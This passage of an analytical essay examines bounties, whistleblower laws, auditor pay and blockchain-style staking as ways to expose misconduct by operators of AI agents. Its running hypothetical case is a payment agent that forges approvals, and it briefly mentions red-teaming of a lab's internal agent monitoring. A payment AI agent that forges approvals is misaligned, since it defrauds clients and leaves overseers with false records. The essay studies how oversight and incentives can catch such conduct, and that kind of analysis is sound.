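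That last result depended on how much more often observers flagged serious requests than mild ones. Suppose observers flag 20% of mild requests, and requests to an AI do twice as much harm. If observers also flagged 20% of the AI requests, twice as much harm would get through. They would have to flag 60% to let through only as much harm as they do with mild requests. The observers in the experiment increased their flagging enough to offset the greater harm, but employees with more to lose might not.

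The observers also had an easier task than the payment company's engineer. They saw the instruction itself, so they did not have to investigate or prove anything, and a flag took effect at once. An engineer may see only the log, and nobody told the payment agent to forge the approval. The engineer would have to object to what the agent did and to the operator's failure to deal with it, and the experiment did not test objections of that kind.

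The observers received no bounty and lost money by flagging, so the experiment supports the view that some people will pay to stop misconduct they can plainly see. It can't show how many more would come forward for a reward. Its most useful lesson for a bounty scheme may be that operators should have to keep a record of the instructions they give their agents, and that more employees should be able to read it.

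### Laws that protect and laws that pay

The new laws and bills for AI whistleblowers protect them but don't pay them. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, to Congress or to a manager with authority to act. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The bill applies to the use of AI as well as its development, so it would cover the payment company's engineer.

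An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages. An engineer on $300,000 who won after a year out of work would receive at least $600,000. That reduces what an employee can expect to lose by reporting, but an employee whose company did not retaliate would receive nothing, however valuable the report was.

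The bill had not become law by August 2026 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections.

A California law, SB 53, covers developers of the most advanced models. It protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. A forged approval would fall far below that threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

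The EU's AI Act builds on the whistleblower directive, which protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the Act also lets people complain about breaches to a market surveillance authority. The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for AI whistleblowers.

Employees who report AI misconduct can be paid only under older American laws that do not mention AI. An employee could seek an SEC award for showing that a listed company had misled investors about what its AI could do, or file a qui tam suit if a supplier had defrauded the government over an AI system. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written to advise companies, finds that regulators still prioritize AI-related conduct even though enforcement and awards have fallen.

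| Law | What the report must concern | Payment for the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Breach of federal law, serious danger, or risk of model theft | None |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, or breach of the law itself | None |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Breach of the AI Act | None |
| SEC program | Breach of securities law | 10% to 30% of the money collected |
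| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | 15% to 30% of the recovery |

### Dangers that break no law

Many of the things that worry AI employees are legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but may not break any law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

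The federal bill's clause on substantial and specific dangers deals with this problem, and LawAI, a legal research group, considers it the most important part of the bill. Gitau and colleagues support the clause but object to its wording. An employee would have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence.

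Protecting employees who report misconduct does not get them a bounty. The bounty is a share of the fine, and if the company broke no rule, no agency can fine it, so raising the share above 30% would not help. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for retaliating against whistleblowers. Even if employees received a share of those fines, they would be paid for having suffered retaliation, whether or not they had exposed anything serious.

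The forged approval could fall into the same gap. Fraud laws generally require that someone meant to deceive. If no employee ordered the agent's forgery or knew about it, a prosecutor might find nobody to charge. The case would be stronger if managers learned of the forgeries and let them continue, which gives managers another reason not to find out.

A posted stake can close part of the gap because the operator and its clients write the rules. Their contract could make it a violation to run an untested version of the agent or to leave an alert unread for a week, even if no statute forbids either. The operator could then forfeit some of its stake for a violation, and the reporter could receive a share. But the parties can only write rules for dangers they foresee. For other dangers, the scheme could pay a fixed sum from a common pool, though the adjudicator would have to judge how serious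 a warning was without a rule to measure it against, and reporters would find the awards hard to predict.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal. In January the company fired a senior safety executive who, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety weeks earlier. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

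At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported the company's first explanation. After the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI added that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, but gave no further details.

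The researchers describe the events differently. Korbak was a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

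*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing three researchers for doing so. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, so he is not neutral, and OpenAI has an equally clear interest in its own version. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and unless outsiders know what the researchers shared, they can't tell whether that happened here.

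A dispute like this can discourage other employees even if the company's account is correct. At a 30% chance of success, the payment engineer's bounty only just outweighed a 50% risk of retaliation. If news of a dismissal elsewhere leads the engineer to put that risk above 60%, the bounty no longer outweighs it. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's handling of their case had already made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

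Anonymity may offer less protection than it once did. According to an anonymous account collected by AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with those records and find out which employees had seen the information. An operator with such a tool could quickly narrow down who had sent an adjudicator a particular log.

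Better rules of proof could help employees more than secrecy can. Under the federal bill, employees would only have to show that their report contributed to their dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of their report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to prove its account of the safety executive's dismissal if her objections counted as protected reports.

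Korbak's case would be harder to bring under the bill, which covers reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company with the power to act. The bill does not clearly cover what an employee tells an outside evaluator, even one the company invited in. Gitau and colleagues point out that it also does not protect the evaluators' staff if they find something wrong and the developer retaliates.

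## Paying auditors to find violations

The payment company could also have an outside auditor read its agent's logs. An auditor has a mandate to search for violations and a contract that sets out which records the company must provide, whereas an employee who comes across one forged approval usually has no duty to look for others. An auditor also has less to lose if a client leaves than an employee does if they lose their job. Even so, auditors exposed only 10% of the large American frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 17% for employees.

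One likely reason is that the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose the auditor charges the payment company $100,000 a year and finds the forged approval. Reporting it could cost the company its $10m stake, and if that happens, the company will probably hire someone else next year. Other operators may avoid that auditor too, while one known for leniency will find clients easily.

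A bounty for each finding would create the opposite bias. If the auditor received 20% of the forfeited stake instead of a fee, it would earn $2m for proving a violation and nothing for a clean report. Reporting an odd payment with a 5% chance of counting as a violation would be worth an average of $100,000 to the auditor, as much as the yearly fee. The auditor would also give up a possible bounty if it warned the company about a weak control before anything went wrong.

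### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way of paying auditors that avoids both biases. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, when a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

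The experiment covered 473 plants. At about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from $700 per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

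Late in the second year the researchers also re-checked plants under the old system. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit.

| | In auditors' reports | In re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, hiding about two-thirds of the readings over the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the new system.

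Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Still, this is more direct evidence than the fraud studies offer, because the researchers measured the harm itself.

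Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the re-checks and pay for accuracy. Pay for accuracy began a year after the others, and the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it started. That suggests it had its own effect, although the timing was not random. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other, because re-checks achieve little if plants can still pick lenient auditors, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

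The regulator was also willing to punish. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Honest audits of AI agents would probably change little unless operators expected the adjudicator to take their money.

### How the prospect of a tip changes an audit

Paying employees to report could make auditors either more careful or less. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* (Nan, Tang and Ye, 2025) models an auditor, a whistleblower and an enforcer such as the SEC. When a tip alerts the enforcer to a possible misstatement in the company's accounts, the enforcer investigates harder and is more likely to discover what the auditor missed, which gives the auditor a reason to do better work. But when no tip arrives, the enforcer investigates less than it would if nobody ever sent tips, so the auditor has less to fear from a careless audit.

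Suppose that without a bounty program, an adjudicator would discover 40% of the violations an auditor missed. With the program, the adjudicator discovers 90% of those that employees report and 20% of the rest. If employees report one missed violation in five, the adjudicator discovers only 34% of them overall, so the auditor has less reason to be careful than without the program. The program strengthens the auditor's incentive only if employees report more than about 29% of missed violations.

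According to a summary by HKUST (2025), Tang's university, more whistleblowing can lower audit quality when enforcers already have strong incentives to investigate and auditors face little legal liability. Auditors of AI agents probably do face little liability, since few laws yet impose it on them. A bounty scheme could avoid the problem by fixing the rate at which it re-checks operators nobody has reported. In the example, if the adjudicator still discovered 40% of unreported violations, the overall discovery rate would rise to 50%.

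The main version of the model assumes that a company in bad financial condition always misreports it, so it leaves out the possibility that the threat of a tip deters fraud. Nan, Tang and Ye's *Online Supplemental Materials to Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* address this limitation in an extension.

Evidence on real auditors is limited. Kuang, Lee and Qin, in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that companies accused by whistleblowers paid significantly higher audit fees, whether or not the accusation had substance. Auditors were more likely to criticise a company's internal controls when the accusation had substance. This fits the first half of the model, in which a tip leads to closer scrutiny, though auditors may also charge more simply because a client looks risky. The study does not test whether auditors relax when nobody complains.

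### Why the SEC limits awards to auditors

American securities law restricts what auditors can earn by reporting their clients. An accountant who learns of a violation during a legally required audit of a company's accounts must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the board fails to act on a serious violation, the accountant must make sure the SEC is told. The Dodd-Frank Act bars awards for tips that would conflict with these duties.

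The SEC's rules also normally deny awards to internal auditors, compliance staff and the outside firms that companies hire for the same work. These people can become eligible if they reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also claim an award once 120 days have passed since they told the company's senior compliance or legal staff, or learned that those people already knew. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had not acted on an internal report within that time. *special rules for directors partners or auditors*, a guide by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, advises auditors to wait the 120 days before filing. The tax authority's reward program is more open and allows outside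 contractors to use it, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Auditing and Accounting Whistleblowers FAQ*.

The limits exist because auditors are already paid to find problems and tell the company about them. With an unrestricted bounty, an auditor might take a finding to the SEC without telling the company. Managers who expected this would show auditors as little as they could. The waiting period gives the company time to correct the problem, and the possibility of an award afterwards makes it risky to conceal the finding.

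A 120-day wait would work badly when an operator deletes its agent's logs after a week. Auditors of AI agents should therefore be able to deposit a sealed copy of the evidence with the adjudicator on the day they find a violation, even if any award has to wait.

### The auditors AI companies have agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord has an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether a company's safety controls work, including measures to stop models from breaking into other systems, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's own board. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but they set no date for the auditors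 to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and, since there is no common pool, presumably pays it too. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards.

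How much auditors can see also depends on the company. Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. It has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two outside researchers with deep access found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, so such access can reveal problems a company has missed.

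Money could still weaken the arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1bn in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. It would have a lot to lose from a falling-out with Anthropic, even if no fee depended on a favourable report. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

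The accord covers companies that develop the most advanced models, so it would not apply to the payment company. An ordinary operator would have to buy an audit on the open market. Desai describes a new service from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional review of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter.

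### Three ways to pay an auditor of agent logs

Suppose a careful audit of the payment agent's logs costs the auditor $80,000 and finds 60% of violations, while a cursory audit costs $20,000 and finds none. The operator does not look for violations itself, so the chance of a violation is 20% a year. The table compares the auditor's average profit when the operator pays a flat $100,000, when a common pool pays the same fee minus a deduction for poor work, and when the auditor's only pay is 20% of a $10m forfeiture.

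| Source of pay | Profit from a careful audit | Profit from a cursory audit | Likely bias in doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee from the operator | $20,000 | $80,000 | Towards a clean report |
| Flat fee from a pool, with re-checks | $19,000 | $10,000 | Little, if the pool also penalises false alarms |
| Share of the forfeited stake | $160,000 | −$20,000 | Towards a violation |

When the operator pays the auditor's fee, the auditor earns four times as much by hardly looking as by looking carefully. A careful auditor also has a 12% chance each year of finding a violation and having to choose between reporting it and keeping the client. The risk of a scandal gives the auditor some reason to look carefully, but only 10% of violations at this operator would become known without the auditor's help.

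The pool needs a different kind of re-check from Gujarat's. Auditors in Gujarat reported numerical readings, and an invented reading would often be wrong. Violations in agent logs are rare, so a cursory auditor could write "no violation" beside every payment and nearly always be right. Re-reading a fifth of the audits would expose a missed violation in only 2.4% of cases. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5m to outweigh the $60,000 that the auditor saves by not checking carefully.

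The pool could instead plant forgeries in the records it gives the auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a monitor sometimes changes what there is to find and checks whether the monitor reports it. If the pool planted five forgeries, an auditor who had a 60% chance of catching each one would miss all five only 1% of the time. In the table, missing all five reduces the fee from $100,000 to $30,000, which is enough to make careful work pay better. The pool should also plant odd but legitimate payments and deduct money for flagging them, or auditors could pass by flagging everything. The test records would have to be hard to recognise, and someone would have to keep them out of the company's real accounts.

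A share of the stake gives the auditor the strongest reason to search, but only where violations are likely enough. If the chance of a violation were below about 6.7% a year, a careful audit would cost more than the auditor could expect to earn, so the safest operators would have no audit to show their clients. Graded forfeiture makes this worse. If the operator lost $1m for a violation instead of $10m, the auditor could expect only $24,000 from an audit that cost $80,000, even at the original 20% chance. An outsider who can re-check an agent's work automatically might still find a share worthwhile, because each check would cost little.

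The pool is the best of the three for routine audits, and it could also change the operator's decision about whether to look. If careful audits exposed 60% of the violations the operator had not found, not looking would cost the operator $1.2m a year in expected forfeitures. Looking would cost $0.94m, or $0.49m with 75% remission for violations it reported first. The bounties in the fraud studies raised exposure far less than the increase from 10% to 60% assumed here. If the auditor only skims the logs, exposure stays at 10% and not looking is still cheaper for the operator.

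Even a well-paid auditor depends on the operator's records, and the operator can decide what its agent's logs contain before the auditor arrives. A factory in Gujarat, by contrast, could not stop an engineer from sampling its waste water again. The auditor would need rules on keeping logs and a way to compare the logs with records the operator does not control, such as the bank's list of payments.

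## Outside challengers paid from the forfeited stake

A share of the stake may not cover the cost of carefully auditing a safe operator, but it can pay an outsider whose checks are cheap and automatic. Some blockchain systems already pay such challengers. Operators post stakes in advance, software runs the disputes, and whoever proves a violation receives part of the stake the operator forfeits. These systems are the closest working model for a bounty on AI agents, and researchers have shown where their incentives fail.

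### From a claim to a forfeited stake

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that runs language models for trading bots, programs that settle bets, and other software whose users don't trust one another. Suppose a trading firm wants an operator to run a model on a market report. The firm signs a request that specifies everything that could change the answer, including the model, the software version, the type of chip and the seed for any random choices. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the answer, and posts them to a public data store with a signed receipt. The receipt contains a hash of each, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text, so the operator can't swap in a different answer later.

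The answer stays provisional for a fixed challenge window, during which anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the run or file a full challenge. Repeating the run takes few resources but puts no stake at risk. Alves and colleagues mention no deposit from the challenger. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that requires deposits from both sides. The loser forfeits its deposit, which discourages groundless challenges.

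A full challenge goes to a committee of verifiers, whose chance of selection depends on their stakes. Each verifier reruns the request inside secure hardware, which decrypts the data without showing it to the verifier, and compares the result with the operator's answer byte by byte. The answer stands if at least two-thirds of the committee get a match. Otherwise the operator forfeits stake, and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one. Part of the forfeited stake goes to the challenger and part to the verifiers, and the system destroys the rest or sends it to a treasury. Under this rule, slightly more than a third of the committee could make an honest operator forfeit its stake, so the design depends on honest parties holding at least two-thirds of the verifiers' stake.

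Comparing bytes works only if an honest rerun gives exactly the same answer, which AI chips don't normally guarantee. Alves and colleagues fixed the order of the calculations, which reduced speed by about 2%, and got identical results in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip. Results from two different generations of chip never matched. Yao and colleagues accept small differences instead. They measured how far honest runs diverge across four types of chip, and their dispute process narrows a disagreement to a single operation inside the model. In their tests, every attempt to change a model's output within the measured tolerances failed, and honest runs never set off a dispute.

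Checking still takes a lot of computing relative to the work being checked. A challenger has to rerun the model to notice a discrepancy, and pursuing the dispute in TAO takes another 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computing as the rerun.

### Why the bounty must be smaller than the forfeiture

An operator can have an accomplice report its violation and collect the bounty. If the operator forfeits $100,000 and the bounty is 10%, the accomplice collects $10,000 and the violation costs the pair $90,000. If the bounty were the whole $100,000, the stake would deter nothing, because whenever the operator feared a genuine challenge, the accomplice could file first and recover the full amount. A bounty larger than the forfeiture would make violations profitable even if the operator gained nothing else from them.

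Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, give this as the reason such systems destroy part of the deposit. They add that a staged dispute can do harm even when it loses money, because it delays everyone waiting for the result.

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, leaves a thin margin between the penalty for a violation and the reward for reporting it. Its validators, the participants who check and record transactions, each deposit at least 32 ETH (the blockchain's currency) and lose some of it for signing contradictory messages. The two signatures prove the violation, so nobody has to rerun anything. Since the Electra upgrade, Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification has set both the initial penalty and the reporter's reward at 1/4,096 of the validator's balance, or about 0.0078 ETH each on 32 ETH. Someone who ran two validators could recover the whole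 initial penalty on one by reporting it in a block added by the other.

That person would still lose money, because Ethereum ejects the offending validator and keeps deducting small amounts for about 36 days. eth2book.info's *Slashing* puts these deductions together at up to 0.083 ETH in a network of 500,000 validators, more than ten times the reward. A further penalty grows with the amount of stake held by validators that offend at around the same time, and takes the entire deposit once they hold a third of all stake.

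Before Ethereum's Electra upgrade, the initial penalty was 1 ETH and the reward for reporting a violation was about 0.06 ETH. Electra raised the maximum validator balance to 2,048 ETH. The initial penalty is proportional to the balance, as *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* explains, so the old rate would have immediately taken 64 ETH from the largest validators. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* says the reward is small to avoid encouraging spam and false reports.

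The same arithmetic shows a problem with paying a full bounty when the operator has earned remission. In the payment company's case, an operator that reported first forfeited $2.5m of its $10m stake, and $2m of that went to the engineer whose report prompted the disclosure. If the engineer were an accomplice, the two of them would lose only $0.5m, a third of the $1.5m harm. Cutting remission from 75% to 55% would bring their joint loss back to $2.5m. But honest operators would forfeit $4.5m for each violation they disclosed, and looking for violations would pay only if others exposed more than 18.5% of them, up from 12.5%.

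A guaranteed minimum award from a common pool needs a similar limit. If the pool paid $50,000 for a violation that cost the operator $10,000, an operator and an accomplice could make $40,000 each time they staged one.

### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose the bounty is safely below the forfeiture. Challengers will still check an agent's work only if they expect to find something. If a check costs *c*, the bounty is *B*, and a share *v* of tasks contain a violation, a check earns *vB* on average. It pays only if

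*v > c ÷ B*

The operator makes a similar calculation. It gains *G* from a violation and loses *S* if someone catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating is worth *G − pS*, so the operator has reason to stay honest only if

*p ≥ G ÷ S*

This assumes that the operator keeps its gain even when caught. If the adjudicator can reverse the gain, the threshold falls to *G ÷ (G + S)*, which follows from the formula Alves and colleagues use. Cochinescu (2026) recommends the stricter threshold in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a design for policing supply-chain records, because a fraud is often complete before anyone proves it.

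Suppose a check costs a challenger $50 and catching a violation earns a $10,000 bounty, while an operator gains $2,000 by cheating and forfeits $100,000 if caught. Checking pays if more than 0.5% of tasks contain a violation, and cheating pays if challengers catch less than 2% of violations. When violations are more common than 0.5%, challengers check more, detection rises above 2% and operators stop cheating. Violations then fall below 0.5%, challengers stop checking and cheating pays again. The two sides are in equilibrium only when 0.5% of tasks contain a violation and challengers catch 2% of violations.

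At that point, 100,000 tasks contain 500 violations. Challengers check 2,000 tasks, spend $100,000, catch ten violations and collect $100,000 in bounties. Operators gain $1m from cheating and forfeit $1m. Both groups break even, and the other 490 violations go unpunished.

Doubling the $100,000 forfeiture while keeping the bounty at 10% of it halves the violation rate to 0.25%. It also halves detection to 1%, because less checking is enough to deter operators. Keeping the forfeiture at $100,000 and raising the bounty to half of it works better. Violations fall to 0.1% and detection stays at 2%, but the joint loss of an operator and its accomplice drops from $90,000 to $50,000.

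This balance depends on violations responding to financial incentives. An operator that chooses whether to cheat will cheat more when nobody checks, until checking becomes worthwhile. An AI agent that forges approvals because of a fault in its training does so at the same rate whether or not anyone checks. If it commits violations in 0.1% of tasks, a check costs $50 and earns $10 on average, so nobody checks, and the 100 violations in 100,000 tasks go undetected. The operator could still test or restrict the agent, but it has no reason to if the penalty is never imposed.

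The payment agent's violations are rarer still. It handles about 250,000 invoices a year, and there is a 20% chance that a serious violation occurs among them. Even with a $2m bounty, a challenger who could recognise every forgery would earn only $1.60 per invoice on average. A person could not check an invoice for less than that, though software might.

### Two models of checkers who stop checking

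Two models from 2023 describe the dilemma for optimistic rollups. These systems process transactions away from the main blockchain and treat the results as correct unless someone challenges them within a set period, usually seven days.

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, finds that the operator behaves honestly if checking is free. If checking costs money, an honest operator and full checking can't last together, because a checker who expects honest work saves money by not looking, and the operator can cheat once it expects no checks.

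In Landis's example, a check costs 1/24 of the stake, a successful theft is worth 24 times the stake, and the checker receives half of what a caught operator forfeits. In the published solution, the operator cheats about 30% of the time. That can't be an equilibrium, because at that rate the checker would earn more by always checking. Under the formulas above, the operator cheats one time in twelve and the checker checks 96% of the time. This correction doesn't affect Landis's general conclusion, which doesn't depend on the example.

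Mamageishvili and Felten, who work at the blockchain company Offchain Labs, give an example in which adding checkers makes false claims more common. A check costs $1, the operator has deposited $1m, each checker has deposited $100,000, and the operator can steal $1bn if nobody challenges a false claim. A single checker looks at 99.9% of claims, and about 0.9 claims per million are false. With twelve checkers, each looks at only 44% of claims, and about 5.3 claims per million are false. The chance that nobody checks a given claim is 0.1% in both cases.

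False claims become more common as checkers are added, because checkers who find the same false claim share the reward, so checking is only worthwhile for each of them if cheating is more frequent. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend using as few checkers as possible, with some to spare in case one goes offline. A bounty open to the public can't easily limit the number of challengers.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

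A bounty pays only when someone finds a violation, so it can't keep people checking once violations become rare. Random audits can, because the scheme picks some tasks at random after the operator has finished them and pays someone to check each one, whatever the result.

The share of tasks that need random checks depends on how much the operator could gain relative to the stake. Landis finds that random checks save little in a rollup, because a thief who could steal 24 times the stake would risk it unless the system checked more than 96% of the time. If an agent's violations would gain $2,000 and getting caught would forfeit $100,000, only about 2% of its tasks need checks. At $50 a check, that adds an average of about $1 to the cost of each task.

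Yao and colleagues pay for random audits out of users' fees and also let volunteers challenge, arguing that volunteers add security at no cost to users. Their formula adds the audit rate to the volunteer challenge rate. But volunteers challenge less when they expect less cheating, so audits can displace them. The table shows where the rates settle in the $50 example if the operator cares only about money.

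| Tasks audited at random | Tasks checked by volunteers | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3% | None | None |

Auditing 1% of tasks therefore costs money without reducing violations. The audits have to be frequent enough to deter the operator on their own.

Random audits also work on an agent that ignores money. If the agent commits 100 violations in 100,000 tasks, auditing a random 2% of the tasks will find two violations on average and has an 87% chance of finding at least one. Most violations still go undetected, but the operator learns that its agent has a fault and loses money if it doesn't fix the fault.

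Auditors may be lazy too, so the pool that paid them to check the payment agent's logs planted forgeries for them to find. Mamageishvili and Felten consider the same remedy for volunteers, since checking is always profitable if the designers plant enough false claims. If the bounty is $10,000 and checking a task costs $50, the designers would need to plant errors in just over 0.5% of tasks. Challengers would then check every task, and the bounties would cost about $50 per task, fifty times as much as auditing 2% of tasks. It would be cheaper to plant errors only among the tasks already selected for audit.

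Landis also points out that someone has to cover the stakes lost to deliberate mistakes, and that if only certain operators make them, challengers may check only those operators. Landis instead proposes hiding small rewards in honest work, where a checker can find them only by searching properly. This avoids staging violations, but the rewards must still be worth at least the cost of the search.

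Checkers can also be penalized for staying silent. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, they post deposits and lose money if they fail to challenge a false claim. If a checker in the $50 example lost $10,000 for failing to challenge a violation, checking would pay once the violation rate passed 0.25% instead of 0.5%. The penalty works only if the violation is eventually discovered. People notice a theft from a rollup because it empties their accounts, but a forged approval on a genuine invoice may go unnoticed because it may leave no one short of money.

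Their most thorough remedy requires randomly selected checkers to post a response. The selection uses a code that depends on the correct result, so a checker can't tell whether it must respond without doing the calculation. If a response pays $5,000 and 1% of tasks require one, the average payment per task covers the $50 cost of checking. Checkers who skip the work risk missing a required response and losing their deposit, so they all have reason to check every task. However, the method needs a calculation with one correct result, so it doesn't work for questions such as whether an agent misled a client.

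### Repeated cheating and collusion

These calculations treat each violation separately. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a stake can deter the first violation but not later ones if each penalty takes a percentage of the remaining stake.

Suppose an operator has $500,000 at stake and forfeits 20% of what remains each time someone catches it cheating. If each violation has a 2% chance of being caught, the first has an expected penalty of $2,000, which cancels out a $2,000 gain. After one forfeiture, the stake is $400,000 and the expected penalty is $1,600. After a second, the expected penalty is $1,280. Each violation still gains the operator $2,000, so it can expect to profit by continuing to cheat.

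Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider that always cheated on EigenAI would earn 5.4% to 8.2% more over time than an honest one, even though the system passes the usual test for a single violation. The longer an operator expects to stay in business, the further the required stake rises above what that test requires. If the chance of a penalty is 1% and each penalty takes 20% of the stake, their formula requires 3.8% more stake than the test for an operator that expects to last 20 days, and about 40% more for one that expects to last 200.

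One proposal is to audit operators more often after suspicious behaviour, take a larger percentage of the stake from those with bad records, and delay withdrawals so that nobody can cheat and leave. In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, these measures cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. Steady cheating became unprofitable when the starting penalty was 30% of the stake. Taking the whole stake at once would also work, but a single mistaken ruling would then ruin an honest operator.

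For AI agents, a graded scheme can keep the penalty from shrinking in simpler ways. It can take a fixed sum, such as $1m, for each violation and make the operator top up its stake before the agent runs again.

Cochinescu raises the separate problem that detection is a public good. Everyone who relies on the records benefits when someone finds a violation, but only the first reporter earns the bounty. If 1% of tasks contained a violation, a lone challenger would earn $100 on average from a $50 check. Two challengers with an equal chance of reporting first would average $50 each and break even, and with a third, all of them would lose money. The number of challengers therefore depends on the bounty, and a scheme can't assume that enough will turn up.

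Adding challengers helps only if they look in different places. If ten challengers each check a random 20% of the records, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them finds a given contradiction. If they all run the same check on the same records, they find no more than a single challenger would.

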